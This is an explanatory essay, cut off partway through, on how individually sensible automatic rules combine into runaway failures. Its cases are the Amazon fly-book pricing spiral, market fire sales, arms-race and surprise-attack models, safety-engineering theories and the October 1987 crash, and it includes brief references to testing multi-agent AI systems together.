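# How sensible automatic responses combine into systemic failure: flash crashes, the 1914 mobilisations and automated escalation

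## What it means for sensible automatic rules to fail together

An interaction failure is a breakdown caused by the way several responses affect one another, even though each works as its designers intended. Researchers have looked for such failures in stock markets, power grids, computer networks and the outbreak of wars. In a small, well-documented case from April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price the same biology book, each based on the other's price, and together they drove the price above $23 million.

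The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a member of his lab went to buy a spare copy and found fifteen used ones from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The new copies came from two established dealers, profnath and bordeebook, and both prices rose the next day. Eisen watched the page until he worked out the pattern. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's.

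Multiplying the two numbers gives about 1.2684, so every complete round raised both prices by almost 27%. Starting from the price that the laboratory first saw, the rules produce these figures:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |
| 10 | $18,651,736 | $23,698,690 |

Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57, within two dollars of the calculated figure for round 2. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, which is $34 away from the figure for round 10, a gap that rounding in the multipliers could explain. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.2706 times profnath's price. From there, the same two rules would need fifty-one rounds to pass the peak, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

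The climbing prices could not have settled at any level above zero. To be stable, profnath's price p and bordeebook's price q would have to satisfy both p = 0.9983q and q = 1.270589p. Substituting the second equation into the first gives p = 1.2684p, which is true only when p is zero.

Each seller's repricing was an automatic response, an action that a machine, an organisation or a person under orders takes when a trigger occurs, following a rule fixed in advance. The trigger here was a change in the other seller's price. Together the two responses formed a feedback loop, in which a response changes the conditions that trigger further responses. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that such a loop can dampen a system's behaviour as well as amplify it. The loop gain is the size of the next round of responses divided by the size of the last. A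 disturbance grows when the gain is above one and dies out when it is below. In the table, bordeebook's price rises by $590,055 in round 1 and by $748,442 in round 2, and dividing the second rise by the first gives 1.2684 again. Had profnath undercut its rival by 22% instead of 0.17%, the loop gain would have been 0.991 and both prices would have drifted downwards.

Both rules were individually sensible, meaning reasonable for the party that adopts the rule, given its aims and what it expects others to do. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that third-party software let Amazon sellers keep their prices, for instance, $1 below their rivals'. Slightly undercutting a rival, as profnath did, was ordinary practice. Bordeebook's decision to always charge more is harder to explain. Eisen's preferred explanation is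 that bordeebook did not own the book. It had an excellent customer record, so it could list a copy, hope that a buyer would pay extra for a trusted name, and then buy profnath's copy to fill the order. The markup had to cover that purchase. This is an outsider's guess, because the multipliers could be calculated from the prices to several digits but the motive could not. Whether or not the guess is right, the rule made sense only if the other seller's price mostly stayed the same.

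In a systemic failure, a system that many parties share stops working for all of them, including those whose rules did not contribute to the failure. The fly book episode was far from that, since used copies were still on sale for the price of a meal and the rest of Amazon kept working. Hammond and colleagues call the episode "amusing and fortunately harmless" and cite it as a simpler example of the kind of loop they see in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes.

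### Broken part, intention or interaction

The absurd price resulted from the combination of two programs, each doing what its owner had set it up to do. When Eisen first saw the listing, he took it for a joke by a graduate student with time to spare, which would have meant that somebody wanted the absurd price. It could also have been an error, such as a clerk misplacing a decimal point or a program failing to follow its instructions. But an error of that sort leaves one wrong price, and here two prices climbed together, in constant ratios, day after day.

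In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson draws a similar distinction between component failure accidents, in which parts break, and component interaction accidents, in which parts that all meet their requirements interact dangerously. Her example of the second kind is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the craft deployed its landing legs during the descent, the movement generated spurious signals, which was normal and expected. But the onboard software was specified to treat those signals as a sign that the craft had landed, so it shut down the descent engines too early and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both performed correctly, but the designers had not considered how the legs' movement would affect the software.

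This is a wider category than the better-known "system accident" of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that the links between them are so fast or rigid that there is little time or slack to stop trouble spreading. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with failures, whereas parts in good working order can also interact unsafely. The fly book's spiral is an example, since it needed no initial fault. They also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because designers can often loosen the coupling or simplify the system.

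Neither bookseller's pricing rule would have produced a million-dollar book against a rival whose price stayed fixed. If the rival keeps a price of $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and stays there, while bordeebook's gives $127.06 and stays there. One can still object that the verdict "nothing broke" is too generous, because by Leveson's definition a part has failed only if it does not meet its requirements, and requirements can be foolish. Eisen remarks that neither pricing program had a sanity check, and a critic might call any pricing rule without a ceiling defective. A ceiling would have limited the damage, but the lack of one did no harm until the two rules began responding to each other. With the Mars lander, NASA was responsible for the whole spacecraft, whereas each bookseller controlled only half of the loop, and apparently nobody was checking the pair. That difference matters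 for everything involving markets and states.

Actual disasters can mix the three causes. A fault may start a loop that then runs without further faults, or someone who has worked out the rules may exploit them, as Eisen and the people he talked to soon began to imagine doing. Someone may also adopt a rule with a good idea of where it will lead, which makes the outcome at least partly a choice. We can only tell this case from an interaction failure if we know what people expected as well as what they did. Lists of causes often omit interaction, and writers on AI policy have complained about this. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that sorting harms into accidents and deliberate misuse leaves no place for effects such as the destabilisation of nuclear deterrence.

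### Why testing each part alone misses it

Suppose an inspector had tested profnath's program before the firm switched it on, entering rival prices from one dollar to a million. Each time, the program would have returned a price 0.17% below the rival's, as intended. Testing bordeebook's program the same way would have shown a 27% markup every time. More tests of either program alone would not have revealed the price spiral, because it depends on the product of the two multipliers, and each program contains only one of them. bordeebook's rule could therefore be harmless when paired with one program and produce runaway prices when paired with another.

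In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) formalise a general version of this. They define an AI agent as unsafe if it ever asks a computer to run a program from some dangerous class, and conclude that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents an examiner can prove safe one at a time may still behave unsafely as a group. The result concerns whether this can happen, not how often it does, and a great many combinations of safe parts are safe.

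Testing the parts together helps only if the test runs for long enough. A single round between the two booksellers raises the price by 27%, which would hardly alarm anyone selling a rare book, but fifty rounds multiply it by more than 140,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with one another, says that question-and-answer tests will generally miss failures among agents because these take time to emerge and build up. It recommends assembling all the agents as they will run in service and letting them interact over many rounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks deployers to test for behaviour that emerges between agents, even when evaluators have judged each one safe. Hammond and colleagues had complained a year earlier that developers built and tested their systems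 in isolation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that even a large AI model that looks like one component combines a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions, which can interact badly inside it.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that interaction caused a failure just because several agents were involved. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in groups of language-model agents (AI systems built on a large language model that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats), warns against this inference. If one agent's fault caused the failure, it is still a component failure, even when other agents were present. Showing that interaction was the cause requires a comparison in which the failure disappears when one party stops responding, such as the one with a rival who keeps the price at $100.

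### Why armies belong with machines

None of these definitions requires a computer. Leveson counts people and organisations among the components of a system, and one of her cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge with the loss of 193 lives. Separate groups had decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, each using the information it had and without knowing how its choices affected the others'. The ferry is a less pure example than the Mars lander, because the crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep in his cabin, but most of the responses that combined came from people following routines.

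Mobilisation in 1914 followed the same pattern. It meant calling up reserves and moving an army from its peacetime to its wartime footing under a plan fixed in advance. A government order triggered the plan, and that order might itself be a response to a neighbour's preparations. A general staff that feared being late could find such a plan reasonable, yet carrying it out gave the neighbours more to fear. Unlike a pricing program, however, ministers in July 1914 could delay, bargain or refuse, and historians dispute how much of the outcome came from interaction and how much from somebody's decision. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an essay from a US defence news site, discusses the fly book alongside the 2010 crash, imagines a "flash war" between autonomous weapons, and recommends keeping a human in the decision as a safeguard. The mobilisations are a hard test of that safeguard,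 because in 1914 humans took every decision and had days to think.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence can help determine whether a disaster was an interaction failure, but each is incomplete. Theory can prove that a loop is possible and identify the condition under which it grows. For the booksellers, the loop grows when the product of their two multipliers is greater than one. Establishing that such a condition held in a particular market or crisis requires other evidence.

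Trading records are the closest equivalent to the evidence Eisen had. They list orders and prices in sequence, so an investigator can see who sold after whom and sometimes infer the rule behind the selling. Motives remain hidden, as bordeebook's did. The records also omit orders that a firm considered but never placed, which can matter as much as the ones it sent.

Incident investigators can draw on internal logs and question engineers whom outsiders cannot, but they still have to choose what to call the cause. Leveson argues that they work backwards from the loss and stop when they reach an explanation that is familiar, correctable or politically acceptable. After US forces shot down two of their own army's helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the official report recorded that the helicopter pilots had not changed to the required radio frequency. It left out that the American commander had exempted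 helicopters from that requirement, which is known from an independent account. A report that names a broken part or a careless operator is therefore weak evidence that no interaction contributed, since the investigators may have stopped looking once they found that fault.

Unlike price data, diplomatic and military documents record the reasons ministers and generals gave, and sometimes what they expected the other side to do. They are the best evidence for distinguishing what leaders intended in 1914 from what resulted from the interaction of their decisions. But the people who wrote them had a strong interest in presenting their own choices as forced, so a claim of necessity in a telegram mainly shows that the writer wanted to make it.

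Researchers can't rerun a historical crisis, but in experiments with AI systems they can run the same market or crisis again with one participant replaced, or with each participant alone, and see whether the failure goes away. Such tests are still uncommon enough that SoK, after an audit of 44 evaluation and benchmark works, lists interaction-specific comparisons among the field's open problems. Simulated crises also lack real stakes, and results from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

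## Theory: how separate responses amplify one another

The booksellers' loop had a gain of about 1.27, so each increase was larger than the last, and prices climbed until one seller changed its price. A loop with a gain below one settles without anyone intervening, but it can first enlarge the original disturbance many times over.

Suppose that bad news lowers a share price by 1%, and that every 1% fall triggers automatic sales which push the price down a further g%. The first sales take off g%, the sales triggered by that fall take off g × g%, and so on. The total fall T, in per cent, is

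T = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Everything after the first term is g times the whole series, so T = 1 + gT. Rearranging gives

T = 1/(1 − g)

for any g from zero up to, but not including, one. Here g is the loop gain. (The sum ignores the small difference between a percentage of the original price and a percentage of the current one.)

| Loop gain g | Fall after 5 rounds of triggered sales | Fall after 20 rounds | Final fall |
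|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97% | 2.00% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.69% | 8.91% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 21% | no limit |

When g is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the final fall. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the fall from 10% to 20%. But in the early rounds a gain of 0.9 looks much like a gain of 1, so someone who saw only the first few falls would struggle to tell whether the spiral would stop.

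When g equals one, each round repeats the original 1% fall, and the price never settles above zero. Real spirals end because g changes along the way. Sellers run out of shares or sell as much as their rule required, slower buyers arrive, or an exchange halts trading. Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 review that the economist Hayne Leland wrote for the British government, describes two such endings. In October 1987, the US market stopped falling at about the time most of the hedging programs then under suspicion had finished selling or been suspended by their clients. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, central banks broke the loop by buying the mortgage assets that banks were dumping.

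### Why a small sale can move a price a long way

The gain is the amount the automatic rules sell after a 1% fall, multiplied by how far the price drops for each unit sold. A firm can tell from its own program how much it will sell, but not how far the price will drop, because that depends on who is willing to buy at that moment.

Portfolio insurance, a hedging technique that sells shares or share futures as prices fall, could commonly require a sale of 2% of the assets for each 1% fall, according to Foresight. If investors who own 5% of the market follow such a rule, a 1% fall makes them sell 0.1% of all shares. In traditional models, investors have a fixed view of what shares are worth and buy eagerly when the price dips below it. Leland calculates that in such a model a 1% price cut would attract buyers for about 17% more shares. Selling 0.1% of the market would then lower the price by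 about 0.006%, a negligible gain of 0.006.

In the crash of 1987, portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion, less than 0.2% of a market worth roughly $3.5 trillion, and the market fell by more than 20% in a day. The traditional model predicts a fall of about 0.012% for a sale of that size. Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, tried to explain this difference by changing one assumption, so that buyers in their model also use the price as a source of information. Some investors know more than others about what companies are worth and trade on what they know, so a falling price usually means that somebody has bad news. An investor without inside knowledge is therefore right to lower their estimate when the price drops, so the lower price no longer looks like a bargain and they don't buy.

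In a simplified version, suppose a block of shares needs a discount of 0.1% to attract enough buyers. If buyers treat none of the fall in price as news, the price has to drop only 0.1%. If they treat a fraction s of any fall as news, only the remaining 1 − s counts as a discount, so the price has to drop by 0.1/(1 − s) per cent. When s is 0.9, that is 1%. The buyers' caution therefore creates a feedback loop with a gain of s, even before any hedger responds.

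Hedging adds to that gain. If nobody misread its sales, a hedging rule with a gain of 0.1 would by itself enlarge a fall by a ninth, which few people would notice. But if buyers treat 90% of every fall as news, the two gains sum to one and the price never settles. With half as much hedging, the combined gain would be 0.95 and the fall would be multiplied by twenty, compared with ten if there were no hedging. Gennotte and Leland's full model is more elaborate, since its investors draw statistically correct inferences from a noisy price, but they also conclude that crashes can occur with relatively little hedging.

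In their model, a crash is a sudden jump to a lower price. Informed investors want more shares as the price falls, while hedgers want fewer. Krause's lecture slides on this kind of model, *Hedging and market crashes*, show that with enough hedging the total demand curve bends back on itself, and over that range more than one price can balance supply and demand. As the news slowly worsens, the price falls gradually along the upper branch of the curve. When that branch ends, the price drops to the lower one, even though the last piece of news may be as minor as the rest.

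The damage arises because buyers can't tell a forced sale from an informed one. In the calibrated example that Foresight cites, the same sales move the price almost 99% less if buyers know that the sellers have no bad news. Leland also gives a real example from one year after the crash, when the Japanese government sold more than $24 billion of shares in a single company, Nippon T&T, in one day. The price hardly moved, because everybody knew who was selling and why. The comparison is imperfect, since an announced sale also gives buyers time to find the money. Leland also has a stake in the argument. The firm that carried his name was the largest portfolio insurer, and blaming the secrecy of the sales reflects better on its product than blaming the sales themselves.

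### When the buyers cannot borrow

A buyer may recognise a bargain and still lack the money for it. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) models a market in which sellers arrive before buyers. Speculators such as dealers and hedge funds buy now and sell later. This supplies liquidity, the ease with which others can trade a large amount without moving the price much. Speculators buy mostly with borrowed money, and for every share the lender requires a margin, an amount of their own capital to absorb a loss. Their total margins cannot exceed their capital.

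Lenders set the margin so that there is only a 1% chance of a loss exceeding it. A lender who sees only the asset's price, not its true value, will take a big price move as a sign that the asset has become riskier and ask for more margin.

In the paper's worked example, an asset has traded at 130, and news has just lowered its true value to 120. Customers want to sell 30 shares, and speculators have capital of 900. The margin per share is about 23, plus 0.7 for every point the price has moved. At a price of 120 the margin is about 30, so the speculators can afford about 30 shares. That matches what the customers are selling, and the price can stay at 120. But if the price slips to 100, the margin rises to about 44 and the speculators can afford only about 20 shares, while the customers still want to sell 25. The surplus pushes the price lower. It settles at about 94, because after so large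 a drop the lenders begin to suspect a temporary shortage of buyers and ease their terms. Both 120 and 94 are stable, given the same news and capital. If the speculators start with a loss of 150, they can afford only 25 shares even at 120, and only the low price is stable.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen also calculate how far the price falls for each dollar that the speculators lose. The answer has the form 1/(k − l). The term k sets the effect that the loss would have if margins stayed fixed and the speculators owned nothing beforehand. The term l collects the feedback, which comes partly from rising margins and partly from losses on what the speculators already hold. Written out as a series, the expression becomes

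1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …

and each term corresponds to one trip round the loop. Taking out the factor 1/k leaves 1/(1 − l/k), the formula derived above with a gain of l/k.

Because the margin feedback and the loss feedback are added together in l, their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose each has a gain of 0.4. Alone, either one would turn a fall of 1% into 1.67%. Together, they have a gain of 0.8 and turn it into a fall of 5%, compared with the 2.33% we would get by adding their separate effects to the initial fall.

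The same lending rule, which sets the margin to cover 99 losses in 100, can also calm a market when lenders are better informed. Lenders who know the asset's true value expect a price below it to recover, which makes the loan safer, so they reduce the margin as the price falls. The feedback term then turns negative, and the loop dampens the disturbance.

Anticipating the danger does not always protect a firm. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) estimated that in a severe crisis the margin on top-rated commercial mortgages would rise from 2% to 10%, and it negotiated loans whose margins stayed fixed for several weeks. Other funds with similar strategies faced rising margins when Russia defaulted in 1998. According to Foresight, other firms had by then copied LTCM's holdings, so losses forced them to sell the same assets, and investments that had historically moved almost independently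 began to fall together. Fourteen banks took LTCM over that September. The firms' sales were correlated responses, which move in the same direction at the same time because the rules, models or information behind them are alike. Adding more traders of the same kind does not average such responses out.

Account records from the Chinese crash of 2015 offer some direct support. *Leverage-Induced Fire Sales and Stock Market Crashes* compares investors who held the same stock on the same day and finds that those closest to their borrowing limits sold heavily. Stocks concentrated in such accounts fell abnormally far and later recovered, whereas a fall that reflected bad news about the companies should have lasted. This is good evidence that the loop existed, but it doesn't show how much of the whole crash the loop caused.

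### Arms races and surprise attacks

Between the world wars the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven ambulances in France, described arms races with a pair of equations. Let x and y be the military spending of two rival states, and let t be time:

dx/dt = my − ax + p

dy/dt = nx − by + q

Suppose two states spend x and y on arms. Each increases its spending in response to the other's, at rates m and n, while the cost of its own arms holds it back, at rates a and b. The constants p and q stand for grievances that would keep some spending going even against an unarmed rival. If y stayed fixed, x would settle at (my + p)/a, so each extra unit of y eventually raises x by m/a. Likewise, each extra unit of x raises y by n/b. A full round of responses therefore multiplies a disturbance by mn/ab, and the race settles if this factor is below one.

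In the following table, both states start at 20 and both grievance terms are 10. In the stable case, m and n are 1 while a and b are 2, so the product is 0.25. In the unstable case, m and n are 2 while a and b are 1, so the product is 4.

| Year | Spending of each state, stable case | Spending of each state, unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 71.5 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 211.7 |
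| 3 | 10.5 | 592.6 |

The grievances are identical in the two columns. In these equations, whether an arms race settles depends on how strongly each side reacts, while hostility affects the level at which a stable race settles. Richardson found that his equations closely fitted the budgets of the two European alliances from 1909 to 1913, though many curves would fit a few yearly figures that all rise together. He also warned that the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think.

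The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether people who do stop to think could fall into the same trap. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), written for the American defence think tank RAND, begins with a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may fear that the other will shoot, or that the other fears being shot, and these suspicions might strengthen a small temptation to fire first until somebody shoots.

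Schelling's first attempt to model this failed because it produced no spiral. He gave two adversaries a game in which peace is worth 1 to each, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, a simultaneous attack is worth 0, and being surprised is worth −0.5. Each side also has a fixed probability of attacking irrationally. If that probability is 0.2 on both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 to a player and attacking only 0.4, so both wait. If one side's probability rises to 0.6, waiting is worth 0.12 to its opponent and attacking 0.2. The opponent will therefore attack, the first side can work this out, and so both attack. The switch comes at exactly 0.5. In the book version, *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) says that the likelihood of attack either stays at its original level or becomes certainty. If neither side has sufficient reason to attack, calculating players can both see that,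 so further layers of suspicion don't make an attack more likely.

The spiral appears once each side depends on a warning system that makes mistakes. A system that recognises bombers quickly will sometimes mistake a seagull for one, which could trigger "retaliation" against an enemy that had done nothing. A side that feels more threatened will sensibly reduce its chance of missing a real attack, but this increases its chance of launching a mistaken one. Its opponent is now in greater danger and makes the same adjustment, so the risk of accidental war rises without either side deciding to start one.

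In *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a historian's reconstruction of the model, Wilson (2019) gives the condition for stability. Each side raises its probability of mistaken attack by some amount when the other's rises by one point. If the product of these two amounts is below one, the probabilities settle. With responses of half a point each, the product is 0.25, and a one-point increase in one side's probability from an outside cause grows to 1.33 points. With responses of 1.2 points each, the product is 1.44, and the probabilities climb until the responses weaken or a war begins. The product corresponds to mn/ab in Richardson's equations.

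Schelling recognised that mutual fear does not always escalate. An opponent's better warning system increases the danger of a false alarm, but it also makes the opponent harder to surprise. This reduces the gain from attacking it, which can offset the added danger. He also showed that a state can be safer with a weaker weapon. In the game where one side's probability of irrational attack is 0.6, its opponent attacks because it would gain from surprise. If that opponent were known to be unable to achieve surprise, it would do better to wait, and the other side could wait as well.

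These models resemble each other partly because of Schelling's training. Wilson shows that Schelling spent the 1940s building models of national income in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes, and that he carried the technique over to nuclear deterrence. Economists used such models to test whether two quantities that adjusted to each other would settle. Because Schelling brought the formula from economics, it is weak evidence that share prices and nuclear alerts behave alike, though this does not make his model of alerts wrong.

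### Two ways for a sensible rule to do harm

A lender that demands more margin in a falling market protects its own money. The forced sales that follow lower the price for everyone else who holds the asset, including people who never borrowed. Economists call this cost to others an externality. The lender might understand the whole spiral and still demand more margin, because most of the losses fall on others and its own restraint would not stop other lenders.

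Schelling's adversaries, by contrast, suffer the damage from a mistaken war themselves. Their rule fails because each side adjusts its warning system as though the other's probability of attack would stay the same, and, as Wilson points out, the other side's next adjustment keeps proving this wrong. Bordeebook made the same kind of assumption about profnath's price. Such an assumption can stop being true when everybody acts on it. A hedger who plans to sell into a falling market is right to expect buyers as long as few others have the same plan.

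False assumptions and externalities call for different remedies. Better information can correct a false assumption, because a party that learned what the others were about to do would have its own reasons to change its rule. Information alone does not remove an externality, because the party already knows enough but has no reason to care. One test is whether a party would keep its rule after learning exactly what all the others would do. The lender probably would, and the hedger probably would not. Many rules have both problems. A fund that sells automatically after a loss assumes it will find buyers, and its sale also lowers the price for the next fund.

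### Complexity, coupling and speed

These models largely leave out organisations and time. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, deals with both. Perrow classified systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is high when parts serve several purposes, affect one another along unplanned paths, and can be monitored only through indirect gauges. He considered dams tightly coupled but simple, and universities complex but loosely coupled. Nuclear plants were both complex and tightly coupled, as were the military early-warning systems that Schelling had worried about.

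Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled place contradictory demands on the people who run them. Operators on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise, because nobody can write a procedure for an interaction nobody has foreseen. But they also need to follow a central plan quickly and as drilled, because tight coupling leaves no time to investigate. An organisation cannot fully provide for both, so in his view serious accidents are a normal, if rare, product of such systems.

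Coupling also affects the loop gain. Foresight notes that forced sellers in a crash need to trade far faster than the investors who would naturally buy from them, since those investors usually decide over longer periods. A sale spread over a month would reach many more buyers than the same sale made in an hour. Speed can therefore raise the gain as well as bring the rounds closer together, because it leaves fewer buyers present in each round.

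Critics have complained that Perrow's theory is hard to prove wrong. He gave no scale for measuring either property, and analysts tend to discover how complex a system was after an accident reveals its hidden connections. A long safe record does not count against the theory either, because Perrow expected accidents to be rare. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins added that very few real accidents fit his definition.

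Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, posed a more direct challenge with their studies of what they called high-reliability organisations. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant, which all ran hazardous operations with remarkably few serious accidents. On a carrier, the formal hierarchy governs routine work, but when aircraft are landing in quick succession, authority passes to whoever is closest to the problem, and a junior sailor can stop a landing. If that is right, an organisation can combine central discipline with local judgement, given enough training and spare capacity.

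In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons, none of which had ever gone off by accident. He documented a series of close calls, in some of which an added safeguard had contributed to the danger, and concluded that Perrow's pessimism fitted the record better. The two sides disagree largely about whether a near miss shows that the defences worked or that luck prevented a disaster. Either way, the Berkeley findings are less reassuring for markets and crises between states, because a carrier's crew trains together under one captain, while nobody commands all the traders in a market or all the armies in a crisis.

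### Why the models cannot supply the size of the gain

A model can establish that a gain of 0.9 turns a 2% fall into a 20% one. It cannot establish that this is what happened on a particular day, because other combinations produce the same result:

| Initial shock | Loop gain | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 20% |
| 2% | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.2% | 0.99 | 20% |

The price ends at the same level in both rows, although terrible news causes the whole fall in the top row and interaction causes almost all of it in the bottom row. The size of the fall alone therefore doesn't reveal the gain. Estimating the gain from its parts is not much easier, because an error of 0.05 in a gain of 0.9 can double the estimated amplification.

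A good fit to one crash does not show that a theory is right, since rival theories can fit it too. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) predict price falls from the quantities sold, adjusted for how fast business moves in each market. Applied to five crashes, their method accounted for about half of the fall in 1987 and nearly all of the fall that accompanied sales by the French bank Société Générale in 2008. Another version of the paper describes the 1987 prediction as consistent with what happened, so the two versions differ in either the estimate or the standard for a match. Both report that prices in two flash crashes fell further than predicted, and suggest that this was because the selling was too rapid. In 1929 prices fell less than predicted, perhaps because sellers took longer.

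Gennotte and Leland attribute the 1987 crash to what buyers believed, while Kyle and Obizhaeva attribute much of it to the size of the sales and the pace of the market. To choose between these explanations, or to estimate g, an investigator would have to know which sales the falling price triggered and which would have happened anyway, which a price chart does not show.

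## Trading records from the October 1987 crash

On Monday 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by about a fifth. The following January, two official investigations published conflicting explanations, both based on records of who had sold, how much and when. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed under the investment banker Nicholas Brady, blamed a small number of large institutions whose automatic selling had provoked more selling. Later that month, the *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988), by the staff of the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), attributed the crash to a massive change in how investors saw the value of shares.

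Much of the dispute concerned trading in index futures, which are contracts whose value on a set date depends on the level of a share index. A fund can therefore use them to buy or sell the whole market in one trade. The most popular one followed the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. It traded in Chicago, while most of the shares in the index traded in New York.

### Portfolio insurance and index arbitrage

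Suppose a pension fund has $100 million and its trustees never want it to fall below $80 million. The $20 million difference is their cushion, and they decide to keep three times the cushion in shares, so they start with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $54 million, the whole fund is worth $94 million and the cushion is $14 million. Three times the cushion is now $42 million, so the fund has to sell $12 million of shares, or 22% of its holding. Another fall of 10% would require it to sell $8.4 million more.

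This is a simple form of portfolio insurance. The firms that sold it used option-pricing formulas, but the results were similar. According to the Task Force, most insurers sold futures rather than their clients' shares, because futures were cheaper to trade and some of the firms had no authority to trade the shares. If the market then fell, the profit on the futures would offset the loss on the shares.

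Index arbitrage linked the price of futures in Chicago to the price of shares in New York. Suppose the shares in the index cost 300 and a future on the index expires in two months. Someone who sells the shares and buys the future earns interest on the proceeds but gives up the dividends. If the interest exceeds the dividends by 1.5, the future should cost 301.5. Suppose heavy selling pushes the future down to 298. An arbitrageur can then sell the shares for 300, earn the 1.5 and buy the future at 298. Before costs, that is a gain of 3.5 whatever the market does, because the future has to match the index on the day it expires.

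Such trades raise the price of the future and lower the price of the shares until the gap closes. Insurers who sold only in Chicago could therefore bring down prices in New York. If the lower share prices then triggered more sales under the insurers' models, the two strategies would form a feedback loop across both markets. The CFTC staff called this the "cascade theory". Arbitrageurs bought as much in one market as they sold in the other, so they added no selling overall. The loop gain would have to come from the insurers' rule and how far each sale moved the price.

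People in the markets knew about the danger. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) quotes a Wall Street Journal article of 12 October, one week before the crash, which reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". But the money under portfolio insurance had more than quadrupled during 1987. Pension funds that adopted it had typically put more into shares, trusting that they could sell quickly if prices fell.

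### From Wednesday's news to Tuesday's rebound

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October with two pieces of bad news. The US trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than expected, which pushed up interest rates. Members of Congress also proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers, which lowered the share prices of likely takeover targets. The table below uses the Task Force's figures to compare the daily change in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, with the value of the futures that portfolio insurers sold.

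| Day | Change in the Dow | Insurers' sales of futures |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 points | $530 million |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 points | $965 million |
| Friday 16 October | −108 points | $2.1 billion |
| Monday 19 October | −508 points | $4 billion |

By Friday evening the Dow had lost about 10% in three days. The insurers managed at least $60 billion of shares, and at the usual rate of selling 2% of them for each 1% fall, their models called for sales of at least $12 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday, though this was an extreme case. A few mutual funds also still had shares to sell, because on Friday alone their customers had withdrawn $750 million more than the funds had raised by selling shares.

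The insurers' rule was predictable, so other traders could work out that these sales were coming and sell first, hoping to buy back at a lower price once the insurers had finished. On Friday, the institutions that the Task Force suspected of doing this sold $1.4 billion of shares and bought $1.1 billion, so their net sales were small compared with the insurers'. The clearest case came on Monday morning, when some American fund managers sold US shares in London to get ahead of the selling they expected in New York.

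When New York opened at 9:30 on Monday, sell orders so far exceeded buy orders that many specialists, the dealers responsible for particular shares, did not open trading in them during the first hour. According to official figures that Carlson cites, 95 companies making up 30% of the value of the S&P 500 were still not trading at 10:00. The published index used Friday's prices for these companies, so it stood far above the price of S&P 500 futures, which had opened on time. Arbitrageurs saw an apparent chance to profit by selling shares and buying futures, and ordered sales of shares at whatever price they could get. When the shares opened far lower, the arbitrageurs realised their mistake and, from about 10:50, rushed to buy futures to complete their trades. Prices then rallied for about an hour.

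The insurers' sales then overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 and 2:00, the insurers sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares, and the Dow fell by almost 9%. One large institution had begun selling shares directly that morning and sold nearly $1.1 billion in thirteen batches. Shortly after 1:00, news that the head of the securities regulator might discuss a brief trading halt reportedly led others to sell for fear of being locked in.

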